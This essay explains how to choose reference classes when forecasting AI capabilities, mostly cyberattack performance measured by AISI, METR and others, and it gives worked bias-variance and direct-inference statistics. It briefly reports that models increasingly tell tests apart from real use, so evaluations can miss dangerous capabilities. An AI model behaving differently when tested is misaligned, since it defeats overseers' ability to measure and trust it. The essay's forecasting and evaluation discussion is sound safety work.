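# Choosing between broad precise base rates and narrow sparse ones when forecasting AI capabilities

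## The forecasting problem and its two kinds of base rate

A base rate is how often, or how much, something happened in a set of past cases, called a reference class. Forecasters use the base rate as a starting point for a new case. In AI, they use base rates to estimate what a new model will be able to do before anyone has tested it. These estimates matter most for dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Forecasters usually have to choose between a large reference class, which gives a precise base rate but consists mostly of cases unlike the new one, and a small class of similar cases, which fits better but gives a noisy base rate.

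Suppose a developer must forecast what share of a set of long cyberattack tasks its nearly finished model will complete. Each task would take a human expert a day or more. (The figures in this example are invented.) One forecaster plots how forty frontier models, the most capable of their time, did on tasks of that length in all fields, mostly ordinary programming. She extends the trend line to the new model's release date and gets 50%. Her colleague uses only the last three models tested on closely similar cyberattack tasks. He adjusts each result for the time that has passed since and gets 52%, 71% and 87%, which average 70%.

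The forty models are a broad class, and the three analogues of the new model are a narrow one. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, but their forecasts lead to opposite decisions if the developer has promised extra security for any model that scores above 65%.

Real narrow classes can be rougher than this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network named Zero Energy as its hardest cyberattack test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run. Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These 23 successes come from two closely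 related models, so they are weak evidence of how much one model differs from the next, which a forecaster needs to know. For that purpose the class has only three members, one at zero and two at 100%. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on CyScenarioBench, another set of cyberattack tests, the average success rate rose only from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

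### What capability tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare models. Cybersecurity tasks run from small puzzles, with one weakness to find and exploit, to cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks whose vulnerabilities form a chain of attack steps. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success on them is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-defended company.

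A raw score depends on which tasks the test's makers happened to include, and 60% on an easy benchmark may be less impressive than 10% on a hard one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the nonprofit evaluator METR, proposed the time horizon as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the chance of success p on a task of human length t. Such a curve can take the form

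p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because p is exactly one half when t equals h.

People misread this number in at least two ways. A model with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so the number does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

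Horizons also depend on the required success rate and the testing budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires 80% success and allows 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes.

### Why forecast instead of waiting for the test

A model can be tested only once it exists, and by then much of the time for preparing has gone. AISI says it tracks the pace of cyber progress so that governments can prepare and other agencies can advise businesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from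 real use, so testing can miss a dangerous capability. With an independent forecast, a tester at least has something to compare with a suspiciously low score.

Tests are also slow. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory that takes a day, but it actually takes at least one to two weeks because the equipment breaks, tasks need repair and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. Building a test takes even longer. Faisal says the experts who built Zero Energy spent five months on it.

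The third problem is that tests run out of hard tasks. An evaluator needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains, since only the failures put an upper limit on its ability. The course of 2026 shows how fast a test can lose them:

- In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.
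- Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February, solved some of the hardest tasks anyway.
- By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. AISI was in the same position, with only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Small choices in the analysis start to matter near the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

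Adding longer tasks makes capabilities easier to measure for a while. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update added longer tasks, and that horizons have reached about a human work week and double roughly every 3.6 months. But in METR's own account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

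This shortage particularly hurts the narrow forecast, because a narrow class consists of results on hard tasks in one domain, and sometimes there are none. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues more generally that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later models, because nobody has yet built benchmarks that would challenge those models.

### Why narrowing a class costs data

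Any new model belongs to many reference classes, such as all frontier models, all models from its developer, and all models of its size. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) illustrates the difficulty of choosing between classes with a man called Roland. If all we know about Roland is that he is a male Austrian, and 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, then 27.3% is the sensible probability that he smokes. If we learn that he is 32, and 35.7% of male Austrians aged 32 smoke, then 35.7% is the better figure because it is more relevant to him. But there are fewer Austrian men of 32 than Austrian men, so a good sample is harder to get. If a survey shows only that between 20% and 50% of men his age smoke, it is no longer obvious whether to use that range or the precise figure for all Austrian men.

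The English logician John Venn described this dilemma in the nineteenth century. He imagined an insurer who wants to know the chance that a man named John Smith will live another year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged 30 survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents in India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith may belong to all three groups, and more facts about him could always be added. Each added fact narrows the class to people more like Smith, but leaves fewer of them. Venn advised widening the class by dropping attributes one at a time, as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in similarity.

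That advice works when one class sits inside another. Venn saw that classes that only partly overlap are harder to handle. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). For a consumptive Englishman, neither class is narrower, and without data on consumptive Englishmen we can't tell from the two figures whether the stay would help or harm him. An AI forecaster has the same problem when predicting how a developer's next model will do on cyber tasks, if that developer's models usually beat the general trend but all developers' models lag it on those tasks.

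Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the reference class problem, gave what became the standard advice: use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The rule doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable, and any cutoff would be odd. A forecaster who required three analogues would ignore two, then ignore the other forty models once a third arrived. Philosophers have since proposed formal rules for when to prefer a narrower class. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in law, treats choosing a class as model selection, the branch of statistics that deals with how detailed a model the data can support. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many such predictions at once.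 Having many predictions to make eases the second problem but leaves the first unsolved, and the first is the problem a developer faces when forecasting a single model.

### Bias and variance

Statistics gives a more exact account of what a forecaster gains and loses by narrowing. Let μ be the average score that models like the new one would get on the test, and let m be a forecaster's estimate of it. The estimate depends partly on luck, because other past models and other test runs would have given another number. Write E for the average over all that luck. Then

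E[(m − μ)²] = (E[m] − μ)² + Var(m)

or, in words, expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance. The proof takes one step: split m − μ into (m − E[m]) + (E[m] − μ) and square it. The cross term drops out, because m − E[m] averages to zero. Bias is the gap that would remain however much data of the same kind the forecaster collected. Variance is the scatter due to luck, and it falls as data accumulate.

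Suppose that in the developer's case the true average μ is 62%. The general trend line, estimated from forty models, has a standard error of 3 points, but cyberattack scores run 12 points above it. The broad estimate's expected squared error is therefore 12² + 3² = 153, nearly all of it from bias. The narrow estimate has no bias if the three analogues are typical, but individual models vary around the average with a standard deviation of 18 points. Averaging three of them gives a variance of 18²/3 = 108, so the narrow estimate has the lower expected squared error.

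The narrow class does not win by much. With two analogues instead of three, its variance is 162 and the broad class is better. The broad class is also better with three analogues if the gap is 9 points instead of 12, because its error drops to 90. So whether three analogues are enough depends on how badly the broad class fits, which the word "reliable" leaves out. The misfit is also the hardest part to learn. The two forecasters can see the 20-point gap between 50% and 70%, but they would need more cyber results to learn that 12 of those points are real and 8 are luck.

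This calculation probably understates the error of the narrow estimate. Sibling models such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are not independent draws, so three analogues may carry less information than three independent ones would. They can also be biased, for instance if they are old or if their testers gave them poor tools. Whichever estimate the forecaster picks, the new model will also differ from the average of its class. That adds 18² = 324 to both totals and leaves typical misses of about 21 and 22 points, so a good choice of class removes only a small part of the uncertainty.

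The size of the bias depends on what the forecaster takes from the broad class. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A forecaster who used the time horizon for general software work as an estimate of the cyber horizon could therefore be badly wrong. The growth rate seems to carry over better. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and METR's software results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. However, the next two models AISI tested were well above AISI's trend.

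A forecaster can trust the broad class if she thinks three results are mostly noise, or the narrow class if she thinks a precise estimate for the wrong population is of little use. She can also combine the two estimates, and statisticians have a standard method for this called shrinkage. In the invented case, if the two errors are independent, even a crude half-and-half average halves the bias to 6 points and has an expected squared error of about 65, compared with 108 and 153 for the separate estimates.

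## Defining the capability and listing the comparison classes

"The ability to attack a network" has no single base rate, because the phrase covers tasks on which the same model can score anything from 0% to 100%. A forecaster therefore starts by defining the capability precisely enough that two people looking at the same test results would agree on whether a model has it. She needs that definition before she can list the classes of past models that might supply a base rate.

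Company safety policies seldom provide such a target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve AI companies and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI is more specific about its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A forecaster would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as hardened.

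Defining a capability precisely takes work. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Forecasters who use different definitions may disagree only about words. Sempere describes a compromise in which people forecast several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. An index is useful for a general picture of the field, but a developer that has promised extra security above a certain score needs a forecast for that specific score.

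### What the target has to specify

A model's success rate can depend heavily on which tasks are used to define the capability. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that these puzzles lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly, which led AISI to build its simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles but completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in only 3 of 10 attempts.

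Tests on real systems form another comparison class. Irregular tested two OpenAI models on short exercises, multi-stage scenarios and FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short network-attack exercises | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
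| Short evasion exercises | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, rated easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, rated medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, rated hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, rated elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement from one model to the next ranges from 0 to 49 points, depending on the row. Irregular's predicted difficulty ratings are also unreliable, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

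Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also separate skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol there too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. But a perfect score on known flaws is weak evidence of how often a model would find new ones. Even a successful attack may achieve less than the target's wording suggests. Irregular disabled the browser's content sandbox, which confines harmful code, in its tests, so an attacker facing a normal browser would need a further exploit to escape it.

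Defining the capability also requires choosing a success measure. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview scored 30% by completed attacks and 69% by steps, averaging 22 of the 32. It also counts as a success if one completed attack is enough. An attacker who can retry unnoticed cares about succeeding at least once, while an attacker who would be exposed by a first failure cares about the single attempt. Time limits matter as well. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median solution times on the Zero Energy network of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Under a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of the runs it completed.

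### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers put into tools, prompts and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. Differences in elicitation can affect results as much as differences between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' cyber time horizon, at 80% success, from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a capable model could therefore appear unable to do the day-long tasks in the invented example.

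As well as varying the budget, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was correct. Resubmission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, while feedback helped most where the model could use it to guide further search. A forecaster who combines a single-submission result with one from a test like this is mixing two different measures. Adding a constant wouldn't correct for the difference, because newer models usually gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a correction estimated from an old model would probably be too small for a new one.

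The definition also needs to specify the safeguards in place and the dates of testing. AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, and Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test. A result without safeguards helps estimate what someone who steals the model or a customer who gets around its restrictions could do, but it overstates what an ordinary user could do.

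For the invented developer, a usable target might read as follows:

- **Tasks:** a fixed, unpublished list of simulated network attacks, each a day or more of expert work, with no planted route and no active defenders.
- **Success:** the share of attacks completed in full, averaged over five independent runs, with no hints about progress.
- **Budget and tools:** 100 million tokens per run and a standard set of command-line and scripting tools.
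- **Safeguards:** off.
- **Date:** the release candidate, in the month before launch.

A biology target needs a different success measure, because a person would do the laboratory work. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift, which is what a model adds to the harm a user could already do with search engines and other existing tools. Some participants work without AI, others work with it, and the model also attempts the tasks alone. The uplift ratio is

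U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

so U is 3 if the success rate rises from 10% to 30%. The ratio is fragile when few people succeed unaided. In a trial with 40 people in each group, one extra success among the unaided group, two instead of one, would halve U. If nobody succeeds unaided but some do with AI, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. Since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, the trial has to use a harmless proxy task. The biology target could then be the value of U for novices on one named laboratory procedure, with the comparison group free to search the web.

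### Candidate classes from broad to narrow

After defining the target, the forecaster lists every class that could reasonably supply a base rate. The counts below are rough guesses at how many usable cases she would find in each.

| Class | Cyber cases | Biology cases | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, by training compute | Dozens | Dozens of written tests, few human trials | Better methods get more from the same compute |
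| Frontier models, by release date | 20–30 | 20–30 written tests, few human trials | The pace of progress can change |
| Models of equal general capability | 3–10 | 3–10 written tests | Skill in one domain can lead or lag general ability |
| Same skill, all developers | 4–11 | A few human trials | Tests differ in budget, tools and tasks |
| Same model family | 2–3 | 0–2 | A new generation can break the pattern |
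| Earlier checkpoint of the same model | 1 | Usually 0 | Training is unfinished, and one result may be luck |

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is practical because a developer knows it in advance, but Sempere points out that even its unit is ambiguous. People count operations at different levels of numerical precision, and some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation while others count two. Release dates avoid that problem. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems, which suggests how large a class defined by release date can get, although not all of them took the same tests.

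Forecasters usually define the class of equally capable models with a capability index, a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's view that cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If so, general capability should predict cyber scores fairly well. Irregular's evasion result is a counterexample, because evasion barely changed while other skills improved greatly. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, so a forecast for a short list of tasks is riskier than one for a large suite.

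Results for the same skill can vary widely across developers, even when one institute runs the tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on AISI's expert cyber tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's earlier report gave Mythos Preview 73%, about four points higher, which suggests how much one model's score can move between reports. Including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, adds another difficulty. AISI measured how far they lag behind the best closed models, but warned that the lag does not predict whether they will repeat the recent jumps.

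Within a family, the latest model is usually the closest analogue, but it can be badly misleading when its score is zero. A forecaster who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have predicted more failures for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do a little, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. When every past score is zero, the scores show that the models were below the required level, but not how far below.

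An earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, is the comparison most similar to the new model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier one. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed an industrial control range that no model had passed before, which makes real improvement more likely.

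Biology has far fewer narrow cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found little research on harmful uplift, and criticise the existing studies, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Because large human trials can take months, the closest analogue will often be a model its developer has already replaced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression trained on past trials. This would let a forecaster use the broad class, but with five trials and five benchmarks, a regression can fit the past results perfectly even if the benchmarks have no predictive value.

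### Why the number of cases overstates the evidence

Sibling models resemble each other because developers often build a new version from the last one. Models from rival developers are also similar, because the developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. A test's faults also affect every model scored on it. The models' results therefore tend to fall on the same side of the true class average, and averaging them cancels less of the error than it seems to.

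Suppose each of n results has variance s², and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to s²/n_eff, the variance of an average of n_eff independent results, gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models, n_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. The six models in the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues are three successive Claude Opus releases and three successive GPT-5 releases. If models are correlated at 0.5 within a family and not at all between families, each model is correlated with two others, and the six count as 6/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 3 independent models.

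This correction can reverse the choice of class. In the invented cyber example, three independent analogues gave a variance of 108, against an expected squared error of 153 for the broad trend. If all three came from one rival developer and had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only 1.5 independent models, and the variance would be 216. The same correction applies to the forty models in the broad class. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about eight, which raises the broad trend's expected squared error to roughly 188 and makes the broad class the slightly better choice.

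Correlation among the analogues is less of a problem when the new model belongs to the same family, because their scores then help predict the family's quirks as well as the class average. If the new model were as closely related to the three analogues as they are to one another, a correlation of 0.5 would halve the expected squared error of forecasting its score from their average, compared with no correlation. Three GPT models' scores are therefore better evidence about the next GPT model than about the next Claude.

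The forecaster rarely knows ρ, and three results are too few to estimate it, but she can at least try several values. Three analogues provide as much information as 2.1 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and as much as 1.2 if it is 0.8.

### Choosing analogues after the fact

A long list of candidate classes also gives a forecaster many chances to find the answer she wants. Suppose ten past models could pass as analogues, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 18 points. There are 120 ways to choose three of them. The top three will average about 81% and the bottom three about 43%. Someone who wants the extra security that the developer promised above 65% can cite the top three, and someone who wants to avoid the expense can cite the bottom three. Each can give sensible reasons, such as similar size or a similar test. This can happen without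 dishonesty if people stop looking once they find analogues that agree with them.

Adding detail to the class makes the problem worse. *Multitudinous outside views* considers how long a particular dictator will live, and narrows the class from dictators to dictators of small countries, then to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Qaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme. The last class contains only the dictator in question. Each restriction sounds relevant and lets the forecaster exclude an inconvenient case.

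### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters who take the outside view set aside the details of a case and look at how similar cases turned out. The inside view relies on those details. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment that shows why the outside view became popular. Students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so imagining the details made the forecast worse.

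The economist Robin Hanson concluded that people should use reference classes to forecast even the distant future. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that the event obviously belongs to its own favourite class. He would trust the outside view only when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. Christmas shopping meets this condition because this year's shopping closely resembles last year's. A frontier model can fail to meet it for a broad class because the model is more capable than everything in that class.

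Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* makes a different complaint, which is that the phrase gives weak arguments the prestige of a tested method. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by intuition, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on his lists of both outside and inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all, and he wanted people to stop using the term and name the method they meant. He also separated reference classes from analogies, where the sample can be smaller and the resemblance weaker. By that standard, many narrow classes in AI forecasting are collections of analogies. (Experiments on how well people forecast from analogies come later.)

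A critical review on the same page calls Kokotajlo's advice too absolute, since people misuse plenty of useful terms. Another commenter defends the distinction as one between looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder rule, to say what you mean whenever you use the phrase, would be sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. The milder rule is enough for a forecaster choosing between classes, provided she names the class and its members. *Model Combination and Adjustment* similarly recommends writing "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which at least implies that there are others.

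None of this settles which class to use. *Reference Class Forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested picking more than one class and comparing their statistics. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. This check is weak if she picks the classes after seeing the numbers, because she can choose several that agree.

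A better defence is to write down the classes, and the reasons for each, before looking up their results. Each class should be defined by a rule, such as "every model that AISI has tested on a simulated network since January 2025 with at least 50 million tokens", rather than by a list of names. The entry should also state any planned adjustment for age or budget. The forecaster should report every class on the list, including those she later discounts. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason, and Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies registered in advance too, in a secure registry run by national AI safety institutes.

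Writing the list before seeing the results is hard because anyone qualified to forecast AI capabilities has probably already seen the headline ones. A forecaster who knows that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy can't set that knowledge aside when she chooses a class. She can ask a colleague who has not followed the tests to write the rules for choosing classes, or reuse rules she wrote for an earlier model.

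## When a narrower class should override a broader one

Writing down the classes in advance keeps a forecaster honest, but she still has to decide what to do when two of them disagree. Philosophers have studied this decision closely in their work on direct inference, which means taking the frequency in a class as the probability for one of its members. In the hard case, which Wallmann calls the conflict of narrowness and precision, the broad class has the more precise figure. For Roland, the figure is 27.3% among all Austrian men, but only a range of 20% to 50% among those aged 32.

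### Comparing the ranges

In *Uncertain Inference*, Kyburg and Teng (2001) choose between classes by comparing their ranges. They use the narrower class if the ranges conflict, meaning that neither lies entirely inside the other. If one range does lie inside the other, they use the tighter range, even if it belongs to the broader class. Roland's probability of smoking is therefore 27.3%, because that figure lies between 20% and 50%.

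A forecaster who always preferred the narrower class would never get an informative answer. She would have to use the narrowest class, which contains only Roland and has a smoking rate of either 0 or 1. Under Kyburg and Teng's rules, she can ignore that class in favor of one with a tighter range, because the range from 0 to 1 contains every other range.

The rules can also give strange results, as some of Wallmann's examples show.

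| Broad class | Narrow class | Do they conflict? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Yes | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.7 | No | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 to 0.6 | No | 0.20 |
| 0.19 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Between the last two rows, the broad figure falls by one percentage point, and the answer changes from exactly 0.20 to a range that reaches 0.6. Longer chains of classes can produce bigger jumps. Wallmann gives an example with five nested classes whose ranges, from the narrowest class to the broadest, are 0.2–0.8, 0.19–0.6, 0.4–0.8, 0.2–0.3 and 0.21–0.22. The narrowest class conflicts with the 0.19–0.6 class and eliminates it. The 0.4–0.8 class then eliminates the two broadest, so the answer is 0.4–0.8. If the 0.19 had been 0.20, the second class would have survived and eliminated the 0.4–0.8 class, and the answer would have been 0.21–0.22.

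Following the rules can also lead to a bad bet. In an example the philosopher Stone published in 1987, 51% of the balls that the Ace Urn Company orders for its urns are red. For its Taiwan division, the share is between 1% and 52%. A player draws a ball from an urn made in Taiwan and wins a meal if she correctly guesses whether it is red or black. Under Kyburg and Teng's rules, she should guess red, because 51% lies inside the division's range. But nearly all of that range is below 50%. If every value in it were equally likely, the chance of red would be 26.5%, so she should guess black.

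The rules fail here because they use only the endpoints of a range. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 usually comes from a sample in which about 40% had the trait. That sample is evidence against a true rate of 0.2, but the rules keep a broad rate of 0.2 as if the sample supported it.

### The argument from accuracy

Most writers took the preference for narrower classes as obvious. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, gives an argument for it based on accuracy. Suppose a share f of a class has some trait, and a forecaster who can't tell the members apart gives each of them the same probability v. Her average squared error is

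f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v² = (v − f)² + f(1 − f)

She cannot change the last term, and the one before it is zero when v equals f. Forecasting the class's own frequency therefore gives a lower average squared error than forecasting any other number, including the frequency of a broader class. The gain can be small. If 35.7% of Austrian men aged 32 smoke, forecasting 27.3% for each of them instead of 35.7% raises the average squared error only from about 0.230 to 0.237, because most of the error comes from not knowing which of the men smoke.

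Thorn proves the same result for every proper scoring rule, meaning any measure of accuracy under which people expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe. If the forecaster doesn't know f, her best choice is its expected value, which Thorn calls the expected frequency. This is the average of f's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The forecaster then no longer has to choose between the two classes. She always forecasts for the narrowest class and uses the broad one to help estimate the narrow frequency.

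The proof assumes that the forecaster measures accuracy by squared error. With absolute error, she would do best by giving every 32-year-old Austrian man a zero probability of smoking, since fewer than half of them smoke. The proof also assumes that she cares about her average accuracy over the whole class, or about a member drawn from it at random, and someone with a single decision to make may care about neither. The philosopher John Pollock replied that "all cases are single cases", and that people who reason this way in each case will tend to be right.

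The most doubtful assumption is that the probabilities she assigns to the possible values of f match how often such values occur. Thorn accepts that the argument's strength depends on this assumption.

### Random subsets and chosen classes

Thorn finds those probabilities by counting. His example is Bill, a soldier in Company B, which has 100 members, 25 of them non-commissioned officers (NCOs) such as sergeants. Bill belongs to the company's ten-member command unit, which has either two or three NCOs. Thorn treats the unit as one of the possible groups of ten company members. Of the groups with two or three NCOs, slightly more than half have two. The expected share of NCOs in the unit is therefore just under 25%, and so is Bill's probability of being one.

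This method works better in cases like Stone's, at least when the classes are small. Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, considers a rate of 0.5 for the broad class and a range of 0 to 0.5 for the narrow one. With 1,000 members in the broad class and 100 in the narrow one, the expected frequency is about 0.465, whereas Kyburg and Teng's rules would give 0.5. The same calculation with Stone's figures gives about 0.48, so the player should guess black. But if both classes are a hundred times larger, the answer returns to 0.51 and she should guess red.

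Wallmann objects that the method gives too much weight to whichever possible value is closest to the broad rate. If the command unit has either 20% or 40% NCOs, Bill's probability is about 0.27. Replacing the 40% with 50%, 60% or 70% lowers his probability to 0.246, 0.216 or 0.203 respectively. Some fall is reasonable, because a more extreme alternative deserves less weight, but Thorn's weights reduce it too much. When the alternatives are 20% and 70%, they favour 20% by 156 to 1.

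The odds are so extreme because random subsets closely resemble the whole. If k people are drawn at random from a much larger group in which a share f has a trait, the share of those k people with the trait has a standard deviation of about √(f(1 − f)/k), which shrinks as k grows. Pollock, whose theory also relies on arbitrary subsets, notes that 99% of all subsets of ten million objects have a size within 0.08% of five million.

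However, people choose reference classes by traits they expect to make a difference, rather than at random. They use age, education and poverty to predict smoking, for example, and American smoking rates do vary strongly with these. If 10,000 Austrian men aged 32 were a random subset of Austrian men, their smoking rate would have a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point around 27.3%. Wallmann's figure of 35.7% is 8.4 points away, or about 19 standard deviations. He therefore compares a narrow class only with other subclasses that people actually use, and calls the distribution of their frequencies the natural distribution.

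Thorn conceded part of this after Wallmann sent him examples. In one, 80% of a broad class of 10,000 have a trait, and a sample makes it virtually certain that the rate in a narrow class of 1,000 is between 45% and 55%. Thorn's original method gives 54.97%, almost as close to 80% as the range allows. He calls this implausible, although he would defend it if the range came from a full count rather than a sample.

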